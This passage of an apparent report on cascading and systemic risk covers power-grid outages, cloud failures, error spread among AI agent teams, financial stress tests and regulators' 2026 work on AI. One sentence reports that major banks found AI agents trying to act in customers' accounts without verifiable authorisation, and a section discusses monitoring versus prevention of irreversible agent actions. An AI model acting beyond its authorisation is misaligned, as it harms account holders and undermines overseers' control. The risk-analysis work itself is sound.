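| 40% | 53% | 0 |

A single network gets steadily worse as the initial loss grows and breaks up completely only when that loss reaches 75%, whereas a pair of interdependent networks collapses suddenly at about 39%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast between gradual breakdown and abrupt collapse. Variation in the number of connections protects a single network from random failures but makes an interdependent pair more fragile, because a well-connected member of one network may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other.

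Branching models can include this dependence by using a separate R for each kind of failure and each kind of consequence. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) did this for power grids, combining transmission line failures with loss of supply to customers.

Two systems that look safe separately can be risky together. In an invented example, each failed electricity substation brings down an average of 0.2 other substations and three phone masts. Each failed mast brings down an average of 0.2 other masts and, because engineers use the masts to control substations, 0.1 substations. An electricity regulator who looks only at substations calculates an R of 0.2 and expects an average of 1.25 failures per cascade. A telecoms regulator who looks only at masts gets the same answer. In the combined system, the overall R is about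 0.75, and a cascade that starts with one failed substation includes an average of about 2.4 failed substations and 8.8 failed masts.

### Evidence from power grids

Power companies record the time of every line failure, so researchers can test these models against real data. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, used 14 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs a network of more than 600 lines in the north-western United States. The records included 10,942 automatic outages. The researchers counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one. Within each cascade, they started a new "generation" of outages after any gap of more than a minute.

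Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation. Each outage led to an average of 0.28 outages in the next generation, so each initial outage resulted in about 1.4 outages in total, including itself.

| Cascades | R | Outages per initial outage | Share of cascades with more than 10 outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| Weather-related | 0.55 | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| Not weather-related | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.2% |

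The higher R in bad weather doesn't prove that failures spread more easily then. A storm that knocks down five lines in an hour, each independently, looks the same in these records as one failure that causes four others. Dobson and colleagues estimate that 4–6% of all outages were independent failures that their method counted as part of a cascade, but they expect the share to be higher in storms. Their R therefore mixes true spreading with common causes. This distinction matters for prevention, though it may not matter to an operator dealing with five broken lines in an hour.

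A constant R also underestimates how often the largest cascades occur. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, examined the same outages and found that the chance of another generation rises as a cascade continues. On Dobson's fitted curve, this chance is about 17% after the first generation, 38% after the second and 67% after the fifth. About one cascade in 200 reaches a tenth generation. If R had stayed at 0.28, at most one in 80,000 would have done so.

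Part of this rise may come from mixing different conditions, since the longest cascades tend to happen on the worst days. But storms alone don't explain it, because Dobson found the same pattern when he separated cascades during storms from the rest. The rise may also occur because each failure pushes more electricity onto the remaining lines. In either case, an assessor who estimates R mainly from short, common cascades will greatly underestimate the long ones.

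Dobson calculates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the probability of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. This utility would take about two years to record that many.

### The few lines behind large blackouts

Records of one utility show how often cascades grow but not which lines are responsible. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada, using 46 sets of official data for different years, seasons and levels of demand. In each run, they removed three lines at random and recalculated how electricity would flow through the rest. If a line overheated, they removed it too and repeated the calculation. The simulated cascades were about as large as those in the Bonneville records.

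Only 10.8% of the power lines ever failed from overload or a similar direct cause, and a fifth of those, or about 2% of all lines, accounted for 85% of such failures. Even fewer lines were vulnerable under any one set of conditions, with an average of 48 out of 7,637 in Texas. Most other lines that lost power during a cascade did so only because these failures had cut them off.

The initial failures that led to large blackouts were closer to the vulnerable lines, and to one another, than the initial failures that did little damage. This resembles Watts's explanation, in which the outcome depends on whether a shock occurs near a vulnerable cluster. In a second paper, *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), the same researchers found that some lines tend to fail together, often in surprisingly large groups.

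The result is encouraging for prevention because the same few lines fail repeatedly, so engineers can strengthen those first. Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening them could make other lines vulnerable. Identifying the lines also required detailed data on the whole grid, which the researchers got by signing a non-disclosure agreement. The average size of a cascade varied by a factor of ten to a hundred between conditions, so a list of weak points made when afternoon demand is low could be badly out of date by the evening peak.

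### CrowdStrike and the cloud outages

One failure that did not involve AI began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Hospitals postponed appointments, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

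Most of the crashes had one common cause, although people often describe the outage as a cascade. A crashed computer did not crash its neighbours, so in a branching model all 8.5 million belong to the first generation. The failures spread afterwards. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its system for matching crews to flights couldn't keep up with the changes. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would have made the first generation smaller, but it would not have fixed Delta's crew system, which another shock could have overwhelmed.

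The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 was a cascade in the stricter sense. According to Amazon's account, it went through these stages in the company's data centres in northern Virginia:

1. Two automatic programs interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service.
2. The system that manages Amazon's rentable servers relied on that database and lost track of the machines it controlled.
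3. Engineers restored the database in under three hours. The management system then had so many machines to reconnect that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and the backlog grew.
4. New servers started without working network connections. Automatic health checks wrongly judged some equipment to be faulty and took it out of service.

Full recovery took more than 14 hours, during which banks, messaging apps and many other services around the world went down. The third stage is the same queueing problem that an overloaded incident team faces, except that the work backs up on computers instead of staff. It also shows that repairing the first failure doesn't always stop the failures it caused.

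An AI system was part of the chain of events behind the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, but it made no mistake, and a safety test of it would have found nothing wrong. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and uses a machine-learning model to recognise automated visitors. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that the model needed. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software reading it crashed across Cloudflare's network. Many people couldn't reach services including ChatGPT and X.

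AI providers can fail in similar ways. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI said that new monitoring software had overloaded the systems that control its servers. Stored copies of internal addresses kept everything working for a short time, which made the problem hard to see while engineers were still rolling out the software. The overload then locked them out of the tools they needed to remove the software.

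These cases are evidence that digital failures spread, but they can't be used to estimate R, because investigators chose to write about them for their size. Dobson and colleagues included thousands of outages that went no further, and warn that leaving them out would bias the results towards damaging outages. No comparable record exists for small failures at cloud and AI companies.

### How errors spread among AI agents

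When AI agents pass work to one another, an error by one can become an input for the next. Researchers can test this by inserting an error and running the same task again.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, built six kinds of agent team, including chains, debates, voting groups and a hierarchy. They gave each team questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, and tried three Qwen language models. In some runs, they put a factual error into information that every agent received, and in others they gave the error to only one agent.

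| Who received the error | Average fall in accuracy, across the three models |
|---|---|
| All agents | 16 to 27 percentage points |
| One agent | About 2 to 4 percentage points |

In these teams, an error that reached everyone at the start did much more damage than an error that had to spread. The team's arrangement also mattered. When all agents shared an error and used the oldest of the three models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a densely connected team, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that revised its work after feedback. In an earlier study of faulty agents, published in 2025, Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies held up better than chains or flat groups.

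Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that arose naturally in 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent received the original request and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. When claims passed from one agent to the next, 7.3% became worse and 54.6% were corrected or weakened. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because later agents removed or distorted some true claims.

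Errors shrank along the chain, which could mean that later agents corrected earlier ones, or only that the model in the last position made fewer unsupported claims. GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 always went third. The average score that Jamshidi and colleagues report for Llama 3 is identical, to six decimal places, to the score for the last position in the three-agent chains, and GPT-5.3's average is identical to the average for the first position. Running the same models in a different order would separate the two explanations.

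An average score can also hide the cases that matter most. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a *false consensus* as the point at which the share of agents that accept a false claim exceeds a set limit and stays above it for several rounds. Such a measure distinguishes errors that agents briefly repeat and then drop from errors they no longer question. It would also reveal a team that usually corrects errors but occasionally adopts one completely, as in Watts's densely connected networks.

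Yu and colleagues then tested whether measurements of single agents can predict what happens to a whole team. They ran the same question with and without an error, and another AI model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. They used about 100 such comparisons per agent to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on, then combined the estimates in the order the agents worked.

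The method ranked situations by how far errors would spread, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the actual rankings. Predictions based on the initial error alone had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.58. The method predicted the size of the effect less reliably. In a further test on ten sets of questions, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and some predictions with the right order were still far from the measured values.

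The experiment is the closest AI research has come to the grid simulations, and like them, it requires a complete map of the connections. The teams were also small and had one shared task. Agents that belong to different companies may have no reason to correct one another, and their owners may not know the agents are connected.

### Estimating cascades without a map

Nobody has a plan like that for the AI systems that banks, hospitals and governments use. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes research on the subject as only beginning. It uses scenarios, such as a power grid in which AI trading agents all react in the same way and make prices unstable. Scenarios can show which connections deserve study, but not how many connections exist or how often a failure crosses one.

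A branching model is the most useful of the three when the network is unknown, because it needs only a record of failures and their times. It becomes less useful as R approaches 1. If an assessor knows that R is between 0.2 and 0.4, the average cascade has between 1.25 and 1.7 failures, which is precise enough for most purposes. If R is between 0.7 and 0.9, an equally wide range, the average is between 3.3 and 10 failures, and the chance of 50 or more failures varies by a factor of about 35.

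Missing records make R look too low. Suppose the true value is 0.9, but companies report only 60% of the failures triggered by other failures. The assessor will estimate an R of 0.54 and an average size of 2.2 instead of 10. Common causes make R look too high. If 40 banks lose the same fraud filter within an hour, a method based only on timing will count 39 of the failures as consequences of the first. Naming the supplier and the root cause in reports would help assessors recognize common causes. In European finance, DORA already requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which gives supervisors a partial record of shared suppliers in one sector.

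Watts's model and the model of interdependent networks are harder to use for numerical estimates because they depend on thresholds and connections that nobody has measured. A small change in either can turn a harmless shock into a total collapse. The models are still useful for showing that a long period without large cascades is weak evidence of safety, and that two sectors can be more fragile together than either looks alone.

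Critics object that such simplified networks exaggerate fragility, and they are right on several points. In Watts's model, failed members never recover, whereas in practice engineers restart servers and staff switch to paper. In the interdependent networks, every member needs its partner and has no substitute, but real data centres have generators and many power stations can be run manually. Some of the same physicists later found that if enough members can manage without a partner, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Watts acknowledged that random networks are not very realistic, and that there was too little data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which of his patterns occurs where.

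Simplified networks can also misrepresent how failures spread. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) showed that outages follow a pattern of influence that differs from the physical layout of the grid. When one line fails, electricity takes other routes, and the next line to fail may be far away. Similarly, a list of which companies buy from which AI supplier may not show that a supplier's customers could all switch to a competitor in the same hour and overload it.

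However, the grid evidence only partly supports the critics. Most outages stopped immediately, and only a small part of the network was vulnerable. But the simplest model, with one constant R, made long cascades look at least 400 times rarer than they were. Simplification can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and there is not yet enough data on AI systems to know which is more likely. An organisation can learn something about its own part of the network by disconnecting an AI supplier for an hour under controlled conditions and recording what else stops working.

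## Stress tests and systemic-risk measures from finance

Bank supervisors have a more nearly complete map of the connections they worry about than anyone who studies AI failures. They can order a bank to disclose whom it owes, what it owns and how much it could lose. Since the 2008 crisis, economists have used such data, along with share prices, to estimate how much each bank adds to systemic risk.

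### Measures based on share prices

Banks commonly measure their own risk by *value at risk* (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed in only a small share of periods. If a bank's 1% weekly VaR is 12%, it expects to lose more than 12% of its value in one week out of 100.

Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended this idea to the whole system. Their measure, *CoVaR*, is the VaR of the financial system on condition that one bank is in distress. If X is the system's loss, the 1% CoVaR is the number for which

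Pr(X > CoVaR | the bank's loss equals its own VaR) = 1%

ΔCoVaR, a bank's contribution to systemic risk, is the system's VaR in a week when the bank's loss equals its own VaR, minus the system's VaR in a week when the bank has its typical (median) loss. In the simplest version, a regression estimates how much the system's 1% VaR rises for each percentage point the bank loses, and ΔCoVaR is that slope times the gap between the bank's VaR and its median loss. Suppose one bank has a VaR of 20% and a slope of 0.1, while another has a VaR of 12% and a slope of 0.4. If both have a median loss of zero, their contributions are 2 and 4.8 percentage points, so the second bank contributes more despite its lower VaR. The calculation needs years of weekly share prices, each bank's debts, and indicators of market conditions such as interest rates.

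*Marginal expected shortfall* (MES), which Viral Acharya and three co-authors proposed, turns the condition round. It is a bank's average loss on the days when the whole market does worst, usually the worst 5%. It needs only daily returns for the bank and for a market index. Suppose three banks make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, and lose an average of 3%, 6% and 5% on its worst days. The market's average loss on those days is then

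0.5 × 3% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 5% = 4.3%

The second bank accounts for 1.8 of the 4.3 points, or 42%, although it makes up 30% of the market. Contributions that add up exactly to the tail loss would be useful to someone with a long list of AI stressors.

A related measure, SRISK, accounts for coping capacity by estimating how much capital a bank would lack after a long market slump. For example, a bank might have £900 billion of debt and shares worth £100 billion, and be required to hold capital equal to 8% of its assets. If a slump cuts the value of its shares by 40%, it has £60 billion of capital and £960 billion of assets. It needs £76.8 billion of capital, so it is £16.8 billion short.

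None of these measures establishes a cause. Two banks that own similar mortgages will fall together even if neither harms the other, which is why Adrian and Brunnermeier present CoVaR as a measure of association.

The measures are also noisy. Jon Danielsson and co-authors found in *Model Risk of Risk Models* that competing models gave similar readings in calm markets but diverged sharply in crises, when supervisors most need an answer. In a second paper, they concluded that estimation error alone prevents a regulator from reliably identifying the most dangerous banks with CoVaR or MES. Small samples explain much of this error. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 5% are only 12 or 13 days. If a bank's losses on those days vary by about 3 percentage points, its estimated MES has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so an analyst can't confidently distinguish a bank with an MES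 of 5% from one with 6.5%. Using ten years of data reduces the error, but the bank may have had a different business ten years ago.

### Contagion through balance sheets

Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe's clearing model (2001) starts from contracts instead of prices. It calculates what each bank can pay when its ability to pay depends on what the others pay it. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Each bank's payment is therefore

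the smaller of (total owed) and (outside assets + payments received from other banks)

Here are three invented banks, with amounts in millions of pounds.

| Bank | Outside assets | Owed by another bank | Owes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50, from C | 100, to B | 10 |
| B | 5 | 100, from A | 100, to C | 5 |
| C | 10 | 100, from B | 50 to A and 50 to depositors | 10 |

If A's outside assets fall by 12, A can pay only 98. B loses 2 of its 5 in equity but still pays C in full, so the losses don't spread any further.

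If they fall by 40, the calculation goes round the circle:

1. A has 20 left. If C pays in full, A has 70 in total and pays that to B.
2. B has 75 and pays it to C.
3. C has 85, which is less than the 100 it owes, so A receives only 42.5 and not the 50 assumed in the first step.
4. The analyst recalculates with the lower figure, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. A ends up paying 55, B 60 and C 70.

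The unpaid debts of 45, 40 and 30 add up to 115, but the actual loss is only 40. Shareholders have lost all 25 of their equity and depositors have lost 15. An assessor who added up every creditor's loss would report nearly three times the true damage. The same double counting occurs when a shop and its customers both report one theft.

In this model, contagion redistributes losses without adding to them. Real bank failures also create losses through legal fees and rushed asset sales. If each failed bank loses 10% of its assets this way, the total loss rises from 40 to about 53, and the depositors' share rises from 15 to 28. Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young derived limits on how much simple spillovers between banks can amplify losses, and stressed the importance of other mechanisms, including bankruptcy costs and falling confidence.

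DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and colleagues published in 2012, counts distress before anyone defaults. Suppose A loses 2 of its 10 in equity. It can still pay everyone, so the clearing model shows no effect on B or C. DebtRank assumes that when a bank weakens, its lenders are worse off too. Because B and C have lent far more than their own equity, the full 20% loss passes to each of them. Each bank can pass on distress only once, so a loss can't circulate forever. DebtRank can give an earlier warning than the clearing model, but it also counts losses that may never occur.

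Both methods require a table of who owes whom, which even financial supervisors sometimes lack. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed AI companies' finances in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (16 November 2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports him as saying that the companies' off-balance-sheet obligations exceed $3 trillion and that complex arrangements could make it harder for investors to identify who bears losses.

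### A stress test, step by step

A stress test estimates how a system would fare under one specified set of severe but plausible conditions. In a typical test of banks, the supervisor writes a scenario, such as a recession with high unemployment and falling house prices. Each bank, or the supervisor's own model, then estimates the losses on every type of loan and investment, and the supervisor compares the bank's remaining capital with a minimum. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), for example, projected each bank's losses on loans and on trading.

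Suppose a bank has £50 billion of capital and £400 billion of risk-weighted assets. The minimum capital ratio is 7%.

| Step | Effect on capital (£ billion) | Capital left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 | 12.5% |
| Borrowers default | −20 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Investments lose value | −6 | 24 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary income over the period | +10 | 34 | 8.5% |
| Other banks sell similar investments, and prices fall further | −4 | 30 | 7.5% |
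| Lenders demand higher interest from the weakened bank | −3 | 27 | 6.75% |

The bank's ratio after the fourth row is 8.5%, which is enough to pass, but the bank fails once the supervisor includes *second-round effects*, the losses that arise because many firms react to the first losses at the same time. These effects are the hardest part to estimate because they depend on what hundreds of firms would do in conditions that few have experienced.

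The result also shows only what would happen in one recession, not how likely that recession is, so a pass means little if the scenario is too mild.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market, passed their regulator's stress test every quarter until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The US Treasury eventually put more than $187 billion into them. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen traced the test's failure to two main problems. The regulator never updated the statistical model that predicted mortgage defaults, even though lending had changed, and its house-price scenario was too mild. Either problem alone would have caused a large underestimate of losses.

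The regulator had the legal power, the data and a detailed method, so its failure is evidence that a formal stress test is not safe by default. But the regulator could have fixed both faults by re-estimating the model with each year's new loans and testing a steeper fall in prices. An AI stress test would need such updates much more often, because a scenario written around one year's attack tools could be obsolete by the next.

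### Working backwards from failure

In a *reverse stress test*, the analyst first defines failure and then searches for combinations of events that would cause it, so there is no need to choose a single scenario. British regulators have required banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010.

Suppose a bank fails if it loses £15 billion in a year. For simplicity, it makes no net loss in an average year. The severity of its bad loans and the severity of its operational failures, such as cyberattacks, each follow a bell curve. Each standard deviation above average costs the bank £3 billion for bad loans and £4 billion for operational failures.

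| Route to a £15 billion loss | Severity needed | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans alone | 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Operational failures alone | 3.75 standard deviations | 1 in 11,000 |
| Any combination of the two | 3 standard deviations of the combined loss | 1 in 740 |

The combined loss has a standard deviation of £5 billion (√(3² + 4²) = 5), so a loss of £15 billion is three standard deviations above average. The most likely way to reach it is for losses from bad loans to be 1.8 standard deviations above average and losses from operational failures to be 2.4 above. Bad-loan losses at least that large occur about once in 28 years, and operational losses about once in 120. An assessor who studied each risk alone would have no reason to connect either with the bank's failure. If the two risks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of failure rises to about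 one in 150.

These probabilities depend on the same kind of bell curve that mortgage analysts wrongly relied on before 2008. The search is more reliable than the probabilities, because it would still identify a combination of two fairly ordinary problems if the true odds were several times higher. It can only combine listed events, though, and the number of combinations grows quickly as the list gets longer. Thirty stressors form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

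The Bank of England's *system-wide exploratory scenario* deals with the other difficulty, predicting how firms will react. In the first exercise, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms described what they would do during a sudden market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of these actions on the market, gave the firms the results, and asked again what they would do. Some firms had planned to borrow from banks that didn't intend to lend to them. Each plan looked sensible by itself, so only someone who had all the plans could see the conflict.

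A second exercise is studying how a severe global downturn would spread through private markets (investments that don't trade on public exchanges). It already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. In October 2026, Bank officials were discussing turmoil caused by AI as one option for the next exercise but had not made a decision, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

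### How insurers limit accumulation

Insurers use the term *accumulation* for the danger that one event will lead to many claims, and they limit this danger with a fairly simple procedure. An insurer records features its customers share that could lead them to claim at the same time, such as a location on a flood plain or a common software supplier. It adds up the cover it has sold to customers with a given feature, estimates the claims from a bad event, and compares that estimate with the most it is willing to lose.

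Suppose an insurer has sold 5,000 policies that each pay up to £2 million, and that 1,500 of the customers rely on the same AI provider. Its maximum exposure to that provider is £3 billion. In its scenario, a serious fault leads 40% of those customers to claim an average of £500,000 each, for a total of £300 million. If the insurer is willing to lose only £200 million to one event, it can sell fewer such policies, lower the limits, exclude some causes, or pay a reinsurer to cover the other £100 million.

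This works only if the insurer knows which policies cover the event. After the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017, the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The industry calls such unplanned exposure "silent cyber". In 2020 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began requiring its insurers to state whether a policy covers cyber losses.

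Some insurers have since moved to prevent "silent AI". Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, produced exclusions for generative AI that American insurers could use from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once.

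Some insurers sell the AI cover that others want to avoid. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's began to cover losses from underperforming chatbots in 2025. These insurers can test a customer's system and cap the payout, which is hard for a general liability insurer whose customers use thousands of AI systems it doesn't know about.

An exclusion shows that an insurer can't limit large AI losses at an acceptable price, but it isn't evidence that such losses are likely. Exclusions also move the loss to companies and their customers without reducing it, and they leave assessors without claims data that would have helped to measure it.

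### Financial regulators and AI in 2026

On 20 January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons criticised the "wait and see" approach of the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the committee also set a deadline of the end of 2026 for FCA guidance on consumer protection and accountability.

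The Bank has since planned to include a scenario about the most advanced AI models in its 2027 operational stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In December 2026 the authorities were due to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. An industry exercise in October had simulated trouble at a global cloud provider.

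Unlike capital tests, operational stress tests examine whether services keep running. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, firms in the 2024 test modelled a hypothetical disruption, supplied data and attended workshops about how they would respond. The 2026 test, which began in April, examines disruption at a cloud company and other suppliers. The Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027, so they may describe technology that is more than a year old. Participation is voluntary, and firms with weak systems may be the least willing to take part.

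The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concludes that swings in the value of AI companies, opaque financing, higher interest rates and heavily indebted governments together "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously". It separately warns that shared technologies and providers are connecting the financial system more closely. The report's summary gives no probabilities for these risks.

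Regulators worry about actions by AI agents that are harmless one at a time. Barr said agents might notice better interest rates or signs of strain at a bank and move their owners' deposits automatically, leaving less time to stop a run (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Suppose a bank keeps enough cash to repay 10% of its deposits at short notice, and agents control 15%. If all the agents follow a rule to move deposits when a rival bank pays half a percentage point more, they can exhaust the cash in minutes, even though each did what its owner wanted. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee makes the same point about agents that work as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

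Such agents are still uncommon in the places where they could do the most damage. Barr said that firms didn't yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, and the committee considers agents' role in systemically important functions limited. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October, firms reported the following uses:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
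| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These percentages are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. One large bank in the 2% could matter more than fifty small firms in the 46%. Barr also reported that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation, which suggests a survey of what firms have installed would miss some agent activity.

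International bodies have named similar risks. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, warned about dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In December 2025 a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board added the speed of AI systems and excessive trust in them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, again discusses reliance on a few outside providers and the rise in cyber threats.

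Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November report cited AI as a salient risk. That figure covers fears about share prices and debt as well as cyberattacks, and it reflects how much attention the risk gets more than how large it is. Estimates of the size of the risk will have to come from work such as Project Logos, in which the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

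### A theory of risk from fleets of agents

The most ambitious attempt to adapt financial methods to AI agents comes from two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, begin with the formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the loan that the bank would lose, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, they replace these with

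expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the agent can affect. If one instruction in 100,000 is harmful, and a harmful instruction reaches £50 million of accounts and destroys 20% of their value, the expected harm is £100 per instruction.

A bank can cover an unexpected loan loss with capital, but money can't undo every harmful action by an AI agent. Nagaraj and Lee therefore measure an agent's risk as the set of acceptable combinations of safeguards, rather than as a single amount of capital.

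In a fleet of agents built on one model, shared faults keep the tail risk high, as in the example of 256 agents. The agents can also influence one another, which makes the total harm greater than the sum of what each would cause alone. In a simple model, if each pound of harm leads other agents to copy actions that cause another 50 pence of harm, the total doubles, as in a branching model with a reproduction number (R) of 0.5. If agents defer to one another more under stress, their errors become correlated even without an outside shock.

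A deliberate attack changes the calculation again, because the attacker chooses the target and the time. If breaking a shared model costs £1 million and yields £100 per agent, the attack is profitable only when the fleet has more than 10,000 agents. A larger fleet can therefore be more likely to be attacked, and it also has more to lose. Nagaraj and Lee expect firms to spend too little on prevention, because each firm pays the full cost of its own prevention but receives only part of the benefit, and this is their main argument for regulation.

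The monograph's boldest conclusion is that monitoring can't reduce the systemic risk from irreversible actions, and that only prevention can, for example by removing a dangerous ability or limiting how many firms depend on one model. But the proof assumes that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action, so the conclusion is partly built into the assumptions. In practice, a bank can often make an action reversible by holding a large payment for a day. The real dispute is over how many harmful actions can't be made reversible, which the monograph doesn't measure. Its numbers are illustrative, and it describes fitting them to real data as the central unsolved problem.

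Limiting dependence on one model also needs testing case by case. In Kohli's simulation of wealth agents, spreading clients over ten providers hardly changed the sell-off.

### Taking the methods beyond finance

Bank stress tests can end with one number because losses and the capital that absorbs them are both measured in money. Capital covers a bad loan, a fraud and a fine equally well. Outside finance, harms have no common unit, and spare hospital beds can't make up for a shortage of fraud investigators. A stress test of a whole society would need either a separate result for each important service or a set of weights that people will dispute. Operational stress tests are a better model for this because their results can be measured in hours of lost service.

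The second obstacle is a lack of data. Even in finance, the FSB wrote in 2024 that authorities had an "even more limited view" of AI use at firms outside their normal supervision (quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability*, 2024). In other sectors, often no authority can order every organisation to disclose the AI systems it depends on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains why asking one company isn't enough. A developer knows its model's weaknesses and its customers know how they will use it, but neither has both pieces of information, and some risks appear only when several companies' products interact. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British policy and has a section on mandatory incident reporting.

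CoVaR and SRISK are unlikely to be usable in many settings outside finance, because they rely on share prices, which a public hospital or help desk doesn't have. The idea behind MES can be applied with only a record of demand. Suppose a public help desk normally receives 400 hours of calls a week, of which leaked passwords take 120, or 30%. In the worst ten of the past 200 weeks, it receives an average of 700 hours, of which leaked passwords take 420, or 60%. Leaked passwords therefore make up twice as large a share of the desk's tail risk as of its ordinary workload. Ten weeks is too small a sample to make much of a difference between 55% and 60%, but the difference between 30% and 60% is a reason for the manager to plan for leaks first.

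Clearing models require contracts with known amounts. They could help trace who bears the cost when an AI supplier fails and its customers demand compensation. They are of little use for bad medical advice, because it creates no debt to clear.

Reverse stress tests need the least new information to start. A hospital can define failure as 24 hours in which it can't admit emergency patients, then ask its staff which combinations of an AI system outage, a staff shortage and a surge of patients would cause that. The staff may not be able to estimate the probability of any combination, but they can find out whether two ordinary problems are enough.

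A health ministry could then use the Bank's method of comparing plans. If twelve hospitals each intend to call the same agency for temporary nurses when their AI scheduling system fails, each plan may look adequate on its own even though the agency has enough nurses for only three hospitals.

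## Producing the combined estimate

A stress test shows what would happen under one set of conditions. To estimate total risk, an assessor needs the range of possible years, from quiet to disastrous, with a probability for each. The assessor can get this by using a Bayesian network to describe how the parts affect one another, then simulating thousands of possible years.

### A small network

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events, with arrows from each event to the others whose probability it directly changes. In this invented example, a city has one team that investigates both data breaches and fraud.

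| Part of the network | Value for one year |
|---|---|
| A new attack tool spreads among criminals | 10% |
| A wave of data breaches | 60% with the tool, 5% without it |
| A wave of fraud | 50% with the tool, 5% without it |
| Loss | £20 million from breaches alone, £30 million from fraud alone, £100 million from both |

The tool is a common cause of both waves. The waves also interact, because the team can't keep up with both at once. Together they cost £50 million more than the sum of their separate losses.

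The chance of a breach wave is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%, and the chance of a fraud wave is 9.5%. The chance of both in the same year is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 3.2%

An assessor who knew the two rates but not about the tool would multiply 10.5% by 9.5% and get 1.0%.

The network can also be used to infer causes from their effects. Once a breach wave has begun, the probability that the tool is circulating rises from 10% to 57%, and the probability of a fraud wave that year rises from 9.5% to 31%. The city could then hire investigators before any fraud starts.

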